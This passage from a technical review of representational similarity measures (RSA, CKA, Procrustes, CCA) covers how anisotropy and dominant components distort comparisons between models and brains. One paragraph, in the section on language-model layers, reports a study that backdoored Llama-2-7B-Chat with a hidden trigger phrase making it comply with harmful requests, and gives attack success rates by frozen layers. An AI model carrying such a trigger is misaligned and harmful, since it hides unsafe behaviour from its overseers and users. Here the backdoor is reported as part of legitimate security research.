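Agreement between corrections means little if they do nearly the same thing. For example, PCA and ZCA whitening always give the same cosines, and standardization and whitening nearly agree when the coordinates are almost uncorrelated. It is more useful to compare centering, which keeps the dominant directions, top-component removal, which deletes them, and whitening, which gives all directions equal weight. If one group of inputs remains more similar than another under all three, the difference doesn't depend on a particular weighting of the dominant directions. It could still come from text length or topic, which can affect many directions at once.

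If a result disappears when the top components are removed, it depends on those components. It may still be real, so the next step is to check whether the components track the concept in question or something else, such as word frequency or position. A result that appears only after whitening depends on low-variance directions and may be sampling noise. One can check this by estimating the mean and covariance on half of the inputs and repeating the comparison on the other half.

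When corrections give different results, the differences can also narrow a claim. In GPT-2's last layer, for example, Timkey and van Schijndel got closer to human ratings with standardization and ranking, but not with centering or top-component removal. The evidence that this layer preserves word meaning therefore depends on limiting the influence of individual coordinates. Even that conclusion would be weak if they had tried many corrections and reported only the successful ones, so researchers need to choose corrections in advance or report every one they try.

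## Representational similarity analysis under anisotropy

Vectors from two models can't be compared directly by cosine, because the models may have different numbers of coordinates, and the fifth coordinate of one has no connection to the fifth of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brains with models, avoids this problem by comparing the relations between inputs. Two systems agree if cats and dogs have similar representations in both, and cats and trucks have different ones, whatever the coordinates are. A common offset often affects this comparison surprisingly little, but a direction with very high variance can change the result completely.

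### Comparing two systems step by step

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, divide RSA into three steps: computing the dissimilarity between a system's representations of each pair of inputs, correlating the resulting representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with another system's RDM, and running a statistical test. An RDM is symmetric, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 pairwise dissimilarities.

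Suppose system A has two coordinates and system B has three:

A: cat (3, 1), dog (2, 2), car (−1, −3), truck (−4, 0)

B: cat (2, 1, 1), dog (1, 2, 1), car (−1, −2, 0), truck (−2, −1, −2)

Both sets already have a mean of zero. Taking 1 minus the cosine as the dissimilarity, cat and dog in system A have a cosine of 8/(√10 × √8), or 0.89, and so a dissimilarity of 0.11. The six dissimilarities in each system are then ranked from smallest to largest. If d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two systems and m is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

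1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

The table also shows two altered versions of system A. One has a third coordinate that is always 20, and the other has a third coordinate of 8 for cat, −6 for dog, 5 for car and −7 for truck.

| Pair | System B | System A | A with constant coordinate | A with high-variance coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 1.70 |
| Car–truck | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.022 | 1.65 |
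| Cat–car | 1.73 | 1.60 | 0.039 | 0.33 |
| Dog–truck | 1.82 | 1.71 | 0.048 | 0.36 |
| Dog–car | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.042 | 1.97 |
| Cat–truck | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.061 | 1.98 |
| Rank correlation with B | | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

### A large common offset

The constant coordinate raises the average cosine in system A to 0.96, yet the order of the pairs hardly changes. To see why, write two vectors as μ + a and μ + b, where μ is the offset and a and b are perpendicular to it. Their dissimilarity is

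1 − cos = 1 − (‖μ‖² + a · b) / √((‖μ‖² + ‖a‖²)(‖μ‖² + ‖b‖²))

If the offset is much longer than a and b, this is approximately

1 − cos ≈ (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b) / (2‖μ‖²) = ‖a − b‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

So each entry becomes roughly the squared distance between the vectors, measured perpendicular to the offset, divided by twice the offset's squared length. In the example, cat and truck have a squared distance of 50, which gives 50/800 = 0.063, close to the exact 0.061. The divisor is the same for all pairs, so it shrinks every entry toward zero without changing their order. Small differences along the offset barely matter, because they change a vector's length more than its direction.

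The order can still change a little, because distance depends on the lengths of a and b and the centered cosine does not. Truck's vector is longer than car's, so dog–truck and dog–car swap places. If all the centered vectors had the same length, a large offset would not change the order.

A high average cosine therefore doesn't make an RDM useless. But the derivation assumes that every input has the same offset. If short and long texts have different offsets, the RDM will partly separate short texts from long ones.

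Many neuroscience studies use 1 minus the Pearson correlation instead of 1 minus the cosine. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates, whereas centering subtracts the mean vector over inputs. The correlation therefore removes an offset only if the offset is the same in every coordinate, so it doesn't remove the effect of a single rogue dimension.

### A dominant direction

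As in example (b), centering leaves the high-variance coordinate in the last column unchanged. This coordinate accounts for 80 percent of the variance and makes cat–car the most similar pair, because cat and car both have positive values on it. The correlation with system B falls to 0.49, although A's original two coordinates haven't changed. The opposite error is also possible, since two systems that share one dominant direction can have similar RDMs even if they have little else in common.

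A shared dominant direction may reflect real content. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. In one region toward the side and back of the brain, the main shared dimension separated pictures of people and animals from other pictures. Removing that dimension from the RDMs cut the agreement between people by 30.4 percent. Removing the main shared dimension in early visual cortex cut it by 8.0 percent, and in a scene-selective region by 3.7 percent. A good deal of the real agreement in the first region therefore came from the broad distinction between people and animals and everything else.

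### Emotion concepts in twelve small models

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied RSA to 21 emotion concepts, including "afraid", "sad" and "neutral", in twelve models: a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Each model received the same short passages about each emotion. Jeong averaged the final token's vectors for each emotion, subtracted the mean of the 21 averages and built an RDM from the cosines between the centered averages.

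Rank correlations between the instruction-tuned models of five families were high, ranging from 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 0.92 for Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1. By contrast, the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, because the base version had an average cosine of 0.997, and recommends treating results from models with an average cosine above about 0.95 as unreliable.

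However, Jeong measured the 0.997 on uncentered activations for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", while the RDMs come from centered emotion vectors. Centering removed the emotion vectors' common offset, so the offset can't directly explain the low correlations. The 0.95 threshold is therefore a poor test of these RDMs.

A few dominant directions are a more likely explanation. The cosines in the Gemma base model's RDM had a standard deviation of 0.333, the highest of the twelve, compared with 0.093 to 0.130 for the five other families. If the average cosine is near −0.05, as it is for 21 centered vectors of equal length, these standard deviations give a participation ratio of about 6 for Gemma and 15 to 17 for the others, out of a possible 20. So Gemma's emotion vectors differ mainly along a few directions, which centering does not remove. The reported standard deviation is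 high, although Jeong describes it as low and characteristic of an immature representation.

Numerical precision could also have contributed. Jeong ran the models in half precision, a 16-bit number format, and the Gemma base model produced invalid values from about layer 12 of 26 onward. The RDM came from layer 9, where the values were still valid. An average cosine of 0.997 implies that vectors typically differ from their mean by about 5 percent of their length, while half precision rounds each value by at most 0.05 percent. A single rounding would therefore have little effect unless the emotions differ much less than the neutral sentences do, but errors can build up over several layers.

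The invalid values also restricted the choice of layer. Jeong used each model's layer with the lowest average cosine among the centered vectors, which was layer 15 for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The base version had no valid values at that layer, so the comparison between the two versions may partly reflect a difference in layer depth. The selection rule is also questionable because centered vectors of equal length always have the same average cosine, however well the model separates the emotions.

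Another of Jeong's experiments shows that these correlations can be fragile. When Mistral 7B wrote stories about the emotions, its RDMs in half precision and 8-bit precision correlated at only 0.215, although it had the lowest anisotropy of all the models. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.527. Changing the precision may also have changed the stories, so the experiment doesn't isolate rounding error, but it shows that a correlation near 0.2 doesn't require high anisotropy.

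Jeong also treats the narrow range of Gemma's eleven correlations (0.17 to 0.25) as a sign of noise. But ten of the other models have very similar RDMs, so any RDM would correlate about equally with all ten. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit precision, with and without the top components, would be a better test of whether Gemma represents emotions differently.

The agreement between the other five families is more convincing because centering rules out a common offset as its cause. Their participation ratios also imply that no single direction accounts for more than about a quarter of the variance in the emotion vectors. A shared distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could still produce much of the agreement, because a direction's influence on the differences between cosines grows with the square of its variance.

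### Why rescaling an RDM does nothing

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline from every entry of an RDM and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the entries. This can't change the RDM's correlation with another RDM. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number preserves the entries' ranks, so the rank correlation stays the same. The Pearson correlation also stays the same, because the covariance and the product of the standard deviations change by the same factor.

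Changing the vectors before computing the RDM, by contrast, affects some pairs more than others. In the example, centering removes the constant coordinate and raises the correlation from 0.94 to 1.00, and deleting the high-variance coordinate raises it from 0.49 to 1.00.

With only 21 emotion vectors, whitening them with their own covariance would make all the cosines between them equal, leaving no similarity ranking to compare. The covariance has to come from other data, and neuroscientists have a useful way of choosing that data.

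### Subtracting the mean pattern

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Some voxels respond strongly to every condition, which creates a common offset, and many researchers subtract the mean pattern to remove it. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues advise against this in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (2013), because the mean also contains part of each condition's own response.

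They simulated responses to faces and houses in two sets of scans. The two face patterns correlated at 0.7 across the sets, and all other correlations were 0.3 because the responses shared a common pattern. With these figures, subtracting each set's mean gives a correlation of about 0.29 between the two face patterns and between the two house patterns, and about −0.29 between faces and houses. Houses now look as distinctive as faces, although only faces had a distinct response in the simulation.

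When the mean is computed from the conditions being compared, each of two conditions makes up half of it. With 21 emotions, each makes up about 5 percent, so centering distorts the comparison much less, though the result still depends on which emotions are in the set. Estimating the mean from a broad sample of other text would avoid that dependence. Another option is squared Euclidean distance, which needs no centering.

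### Noise normalization and unbiased distances

Multivariate noise normalization is a form of whitening that uses the covariance of the noise instead of the covariance of the responses being compared:

normalized pattern = pattern × Σ^(−1/2)

In fMRI, Σ is the covariance between voxels of the activity left after subtracting the estimated responses to the conditions. Normalizing by Σ reduces the influence of voxels that fluctuate together for reasons unrelated to the conditions, but a direction that consistently separates the conditions keeps its influence even if its variance is high. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) found that this normalization made dissimilarities more reliable in simulations and four fMRI datasets. *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization* (Ritchie, Lee Masson et al., 2021) tested it on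 three other datasets and found that its effect varied widely, so it isn't a safe default.

A language model normally produces the same vectors each time it reads the same text, so it has no measurement noise in this sense. But passages about the same emotion differ in topic, wording and punctuation, and the covariance of the resulting differences in their vectors could serve as Σ. The correction would then scale down a dominant direction that varies with punctuation and keep one that separates joy from fear. Estimating this covariance reliably would take many passages, or shrinkage, which Ritchie and colleagues used.

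Noise also makes distances too large. Even if two true patterns are identical, their noisy measurements differ, so the estimated distance is above zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that for squared distances averaged over M repetitions, the expected excess is the noise variance of the difference divided by M. Correlating the RDMs removes the excess if it is the same for every pair, but otherwise the excess can create false structure.

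Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions containing only noise, with a slight correlation of 0.15 between the noise in neighboring conditions. Standard RSA favored one of two candidate models over the other in 76.8 percent of runs. Crossvalidated distances correct this bias. They are calculated by computing the difference between two conditions separately in independent parts of the data and multiplying the results, so that noise is never multiplied by itself. With these distances, each model was favored half the time. For emotion vectors, the independent parts could be two halves of the passages.

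Diedrichsen and colleagues also whiten the comparison of RDMs. The cat–dog and cat–car entries both depend on the cat vector, so their errors are correlated, and whitening accounts for this correlation. It does not reduce the influence of a dominant direction in the vectors. With ordinary distances, the whitened comparison is in fact equivalent to linear CKA.

### Structure already present in the inputs

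Two systems can also have similar RDMs because they received the same inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with two random networks, made by adding large random changes to every weight of an image classifier. On 20 images, the random networks' first layers had a CKA of 0.99, while the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95.

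Their correction builds a table K₀ from the raw inputs, such as pixel values, and removes it from each network's table K:

adjusted table = K − αK₀

The chosen α minimizes the sum of the squares of the remaining entries. As expected, the adjusted CKA was higher for the related networks (0.72) than for the random ones (0.43).

Cui and colleagues tested whether RSA could distinguish real similarity from chance. They compared a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection with 50 networks trained on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored above the range for noisy random networks. The correction raised the share from 18 to 100 percent in the first block of layers and from 0 to 100 percent in the second. From the third block onward, no pair scored above that range with or without the correction. The two collections contain different kinds of objects, so the deeper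 layers may really differ. The effect of the inputs may also be too complicated there to remove by subtracting a multiple of one table.

When applied to RSA, the correction can also leave the adjusted table correlated with the input table, because distances are never negative and the formula has no constant term. Adding a constant to the regression would fix this.

The same concern applies to the 21 emotions. All twelve models received the same passages, and those about "nervous" and "anxious" may share many words, so part of the agreement of 0.74 to 0.92 could come from that overlap. Controlling for word overlap in each RDM would show how much agreement remains, but it could also remove real similarity in meaning, since people tend to describe similar emotions in similar words.

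## Why centered kernel alignment follows the largest components

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two systems agree with a single score from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it compares the relations between inputs, but it uses inner products instead of dissimilarities. A component's influence on the score grows with the square of its variance, so a single high-variance component can push the score above 0.9 if the systems share it or below 0.1 if they differ in it.

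### Definition and spectral form

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X hold one system's centered representations, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold the other system's representations of the same inputs. The table K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first system, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

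CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so very large inner products dominate it just as large coordinates dominate an ordinary cosine.

An equivalent formula uses principal components. Each component gives every input a score, which is the input's position along that component. For the first system, let aᵢ be the list of scores on component i, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along it. Let bⱼ and κⱼ be the same quantities for component j of the second system. Then

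CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢκⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ κⱼ²))

Because the scores have a mean of zero, (aᵢ · bⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the two components. The formula compares every component of one system with every component of the other and weights each pair by the product of their variances.

Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave CKA unchanged, and centering removes any shift that all inputs share. But stretching a single coordinate changes the score, and so does an offset that differs between groups of inputs.

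Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that depends on variance, partly because scores that ignore stretching break down when there are too few inputs. They also argued that variance is informative. Their reasons were that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights had similar large components, and that gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks when earlier measures failed. The argument is weaker for language models, where the largest component may reflect only which token came first in the text.

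### An example with ten components

Suppose that each system has one component with a variance of 10 and nine with a variance of 1. If the two large components match perfectly and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100 and the denominator is 10² + 9 × 1² = 109. CKA is then about 0.92, although the nine small components, which hold 47 percent of the variance in each system, have no counterpart in the other.

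If instead the nine small components match and the large ones don't, CKA is 9/109, or about 0.08. Removing the large component from both systems lowers CKA from 0.92 to 0 in the earlier case and raises it from 0.08 to 1 in this one.

Other measures weight the same components differently:

| Measure | Weight of a component | Only the large one matches | Only the nine small ones match |
|---|---|---|---|
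| Linear CKA | Variance squared | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | Variance | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | Equal | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Normalized Bures similarity comes from Procrustes analysis, which rotates one system's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible. Bures similarity and CKA both start from XᵀY, the matrix of covariances between the two systems' coordinates, up to a constant factor. The singular values of this matrix measure the strength of its separate patterns. CKA adds up the squares of these values, while Bures similarity adds up the values themselves. The angular Procrustes distance is the arccosine of Bures similarity, so the two always rank pairs of systems the same way.

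Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each system, along which the inputs' scores correlate most strongly, and then repeats the search for further pairs. Stretching a direction doesn't change a correlation, so CCA in effect whitens both systems. It therefore risks the opposite error, amplifying low-variance noise. It also easily finds chance correlations. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.77.

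Two variants of CCA take variance into account. SVCCA keeps only enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. Under anisotropy, SVCCA's cutoff can discard most components. In Qwen3-8B, two components hold 98 percent of the variance, so a 98 percent cutoff would keep only those two.

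A component can dominate CKA with much less than half of the variance. Suppose one component holds 10 percent and 999 others share the rest equally. If two models both have this distribution of variance and only that component matches between them, their CKA is still about 0.925. A component that explains little of the variance can therefore make models with thousands of dimensions look almost identical.

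The same weighting can also hide a real match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA for two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong noise spread over many dimensions. The bound is roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original representation uses and P is the number of data points. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 data points, the bound is 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains everything in the original.

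### Blocks of similar layers in image networks

An early sign of the problem came from comparing layers within a single network. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers, at many depths and widths. In the larger networks, long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with each other and showed up as bright blocks on a heatmap. Smaller networks also developed these blocks when trained on less data.

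The first principal component (PC1) held most of the variance in these layers. As its share approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared correlation between the two layers' PC1 scores, and these correlations formed nearly the same blocks as the CKA scores. Removing PC1 almost eliminated the blocks. The blocks pointed to some real redundancy, since the researchers could delete some of these layers with little loss of accuracy. But a high CKA score inside a block mainly shows that the layers pass along the same PC1, and gives little information about their other components.

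In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers traced PC1 to a small group of images. Most images had small PC1 scores, but a few had scores orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect.

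Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of images eliminated the blocks in all three runs tested, and leaving out 1 percent was enough in one of them. Varying the colors of the training images also reduced the blocks.

Background color can thus raise or lower CKA. It makes layers within one network look nearly identical, and two networks trained on the same data look very different if one responds to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones. Neither score measures how similarly the networks represent the objects in the pictures.

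### Deleting components and moving points

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity measures detect a loss of useful information. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. After each step, they compared the result with the original layer and trained a linear classifier on it to distinguish positive from negative movie reviews. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

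| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier started at 80 percent accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent, so it had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected a change.

The spectral formula explains why. If only the largest k components remain, the CKA between the original and the reduced version is

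√((λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²))

In the ten-component example, deleting all nine small components leaves CKA at 0.96. Deleting the large one instead brings it down to 0.29.

The 97 percent also depends on the baseline, because a change is harder to detect when models differ a lot between seeds. CKA did better on a test that compared differences between seeds with differences between layers. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Under CKA, they were closer together than the seventh layer and the fourth or tenth layer of the same model. Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers to separate the two kinds of difference, but it performed most consistently across Ding and colleagues' wider set of tests.

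In *Geometric Stability* (2026), Raju did the reverse and removed only the leading component, which reduced CKA with the original representation to 0.27. By the formula above, a component with that effect accounts for about 93 percent of the sum of squared variances. Raju also split the remaining coordinates into random halves, and the halves' tables of dissimilarities had a rank correlation of 0.95. So the structure that had barely affected CKA was consistent across coordinates, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

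Moving a few data points can have as large an effect as deleting a component. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two identical sets of representations and moved some of the points in one set a very long way in one direction. If ρ is the share of points that stay in place, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved points' mean / average squared length) × √(participation ratio)

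when ρ is at most one half, and they extended the result to larger shares. The move creates a new dominant component that separates the moved points from the others, and the unaltered set has little variance along that distinction. The same limit applies to moving a single point, with that point taking the place of the unmoved group. For one point of average length among 10,000, and a participation ratio of 100, CKA approaches about 0.001.

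Davari and colleagues checked this on an image classifier. They moved the representations of one class of images away from the others in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier was more than 90 percent accurate on both. Moving a single point had a similar effect, but the point had to move much farther.

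They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, while accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original 85.9 percent. In one network trained to have high CKA between all its layers, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest, as the theory suggests.

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. In language models, however, massive activations place a few tokens extremely far from all the others.

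### Optimizing for a high score

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues examined what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did this, they checked which of the recordings' principal components the artificial data had reproduced, and whether a classifier could identify the experimental conditions from it.

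The largest component always appeared early. Smaller components appeared only when CKA was very high, though they appeared at much lower Procrustes scores. In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of dots. A classifier could decode from the recordings which feature the monkeys had to attend to, but it did worse on artificial data whose CKA with the recordings was close to 1.

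Cloos and colleagues also derived the effect of a single component. If noise of equal variance replaces component k and everything else stays the same, then approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Bures similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

In five sets of brain recordings, the measured scores closely followed these curves. In the ten-component example, replacing one small component lowers CKA by less than 0.01 and Bures similarity by 0.05. Replacing the large component lowers CKA by 0.92 and Bures similarity by 0.53.

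In the recordings used to test how the measures relate, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with many Procrustes scores. Procrustes is therefore the stricter test, but anisotropy can still inflate its score. If two systems share only one component, and that component holds 90 percent of the variance in each, their Bures similarity is still 0.90. Neither measure has a universal threshold for a good score. A good Procrustes score might be 0.5 for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another.

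### Layers of language models

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues found in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) that a few components also largely determine CKA between the layers of language models. They represented each input by its last token and measured each layer's average CKA with its neighbors. They used canonical correlations to measure how much the space spanned by the top components changed between the same layers.

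In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the stability of the top three components had a rank correlation with CKA of 0.88 to 0.94 across five datasets. In the 7B version, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets but only 0.41 on the fifth, where using four components raised it to 0.79. These correlations show that the two quantities rise and fall at the same layers. The number of components, three or four, was chosen after seeing the results.

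The first principal component (PC1) hardly changed from layer to layer. The drops in CKA came mainly from the second and third components, so in these models a change in CKA does not necessarily come from the largest component. The top components also affected what the model wrote. Removing PC1 at a layer where CKA dropped mostly changed the format of the answers, and 87 percent of them kept their meaning. In one multiple-choice example, removing the top three components made the model explain and assess every option.

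CKA follows a few large components, so it may be a poor summary of everything a layer represents, but it can still identify layers that matter in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on data with a hidden trigger phrase that led it to comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 35 percent of test requests when they trained all layers, 17.7 percent when they froze the five layers with the highest average CKA, and 9 percent when they froze the five with the lowest.

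Using only the last token also avoids most massive activations, which are usually at the start of a text. An analysis that treats every token as a separate row is much more exposed to them. In the earlier estimate for LLaMA2-7B, the first token accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in a text of 4,096 tokens. If two layers share this spike and are unrelated at every other token, their CKA is about 0.98 even if the remaining variance lies in only ten directions, and closer to 1 if that variance is spread over more directions.

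The emphasis on large components is an advantage for some purposes. *xKV* (2025), which introduces a method for compressing the keys and values that attention stores, points out that high CKA between two layers means their dominant components vary similarly across tokens. Those components hold most of what compression has to preserve.

### Removing the largest dimensions first

Some recent studies delete the coordinates with the most variance before computing CKA. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-2's representations of ordinary text with those of text containing typos, replaced words or shuffled tokens. They ranked the coordinates by variance on the ordinary text and removed the top five from both sets. In *HAWK* (2026), Yang, Rao and Chandra removed 32 coordinates before using CKA to choose which layers of a vision-language model should feed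 a smaller model that drafts its output. Other studies only center the data. One is *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which uses CKA as its main measure for comparing 14 language models.

The spectral formula gives a good reason to remove some high-variance components. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate held about 9 percent of the variance on average across the models it tested, and the top five about 19 percent. The paper describes this concentration as moderate, which is fair for variance but not for CKA, because CKA depends on squared variances. Suppose that the other four coordinates hold 2.5 percent each, that all five are uncorrelated with everything else, and that the remaining variance has a participation ratio of 100. The five coordinates would then account for about 62 percent of the sum of squared variances.

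The case for removing exactly five coordinates is weaker. Chan and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues, whose theorem concerns distant data points rather than high-variance coordinates. If a few tokens create the variance, leaving out those tokens addresses the problem more directly, as it did for the images with blue backgrounds. Timkey and van Schijndel had earlier removed one, three and five coordinates, but they ranked them by their contribution to cosine similarity. Variance is the better criterion for CKA, because centering already removes the effect of a large mean.

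Ranking the coordinates on ordinary text has a drawback too. If typos make a new coordinate dominant, that coordinate stays in the comparison and can lower CKA sharply. The drop could be a real effect of the typos, but the score would again depend mostly on one coordinate.

Removing outlier dimensions can also discard information that a task needs. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* tested each coordinate of fine-tuned models separately and found that those with more variance generally performed better. In BERT, on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, a threshold on the largest outlier dimension did 22.26 percent worse than the full model, while a threshold on the fifth largest did only 0.56 percent worse. Deleting the top five would have removed a coordinate that was nearly sufficient for the task, although other coordinates may have held the same information.

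A gentler option is to cap extreme values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* limits the five most variable coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean when it checks its measures of dimensionality. This would help CKA if a few extreme tokens produced the variance, but it would barely change a normally distributed coordinate, whose values rarely fall outside that range.

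Neither five nor 32 has a general justification as a cutoff, so it is more informative to report CKA after removing none, one, five and more coordinates, and again after removing principal components. If the score drops after one removal and then stays level, a single dimension produced much of the apparent agreement. If the score keeps changing, any single cutoff is arbitrary, and the conclusion should hold across the whole range. Removing dimensions doesn't correct CKA's separate tendency to be high for wide models tested on few inputs.

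## Whether different models converge on shared representations

Researchers have used CKA and similar scores to test whether neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their conclusions have changed several times since 2024, often because of a preprocessing step or the choice of score. The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language models share broad groupings of inputs, while the representations of different language models match in much more detail.

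### The hypothesis and its measure

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. An image and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so models that learn enough about the scenes should arrive at the same relations between them.

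To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They scored each pair of models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. If A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in one model, and B(i) is the same set in the other, then

overlap = average over all i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used k = 10, so an image and its caption score 0.3 if three of the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are also among the caption's ten in the language model. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CKA showed only a very weak trend in early tests. One reason the paper gives for preferring neighbour overlap is that CKA also requires models to agree about unrelated things, such as how similar an orange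 is to Bill Gates.

To compute these scores, Huh and colleagues averaged each caption's token vectors, because the last token alone showed no strong alignment. They clipped values above the 95th percentile to limit outliers, scaled the vectors to length 1 and reported the best score over all pairs of layers. They did not center the vectors. As with RSA, a large common offset has little effect on the scores, but a high-variance direction can completely change which vectors are nearest neighbours.

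### Chance similarity from width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on CKA without being more alike. The first reason is that larger models have wider representations. Two unrelated representations have a positive CKA in any finite sample, and this chance level rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. If variance is spread evenly across dimensions, two unrelated models compared on 1,024 inputs have a CKA of about 0.50 when each has 1,024 dimensions and about 0.80 when each has 4,096.

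In models with dominant directions, raw width overstates this effect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffled pairings of n inputs:

chance level of CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

PR₁ and PR₂ are the two models' participation ratios, computed on the same inputs. A model with thousands of coordinates but a participation ratio of 3 therefore has a very low chance level. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of the models' widths.

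The second reason is that deeper models provide more pairs of layers to choose from. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores tends to exceed a typical one even if all of them reflect chance.

Debiased CKA corrects for width directly. An input's inner product with itself is never negative, so the diagonals of the two tables K and L push CKA up even when the models are unrelated. The debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for the row sums kᵢ and lᵢ:

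H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

Its chance level is zero, but it keeps CKA's emphasis on large components, and taking the best layer pair still inflates it.

### Calibration by shuffling

Null calibration, the method that Gröger and colleagues propose, works for any score with a known maximum and corrects for both width and depth:

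1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported, including the search for the best layer pair.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the score 95 percent of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
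4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

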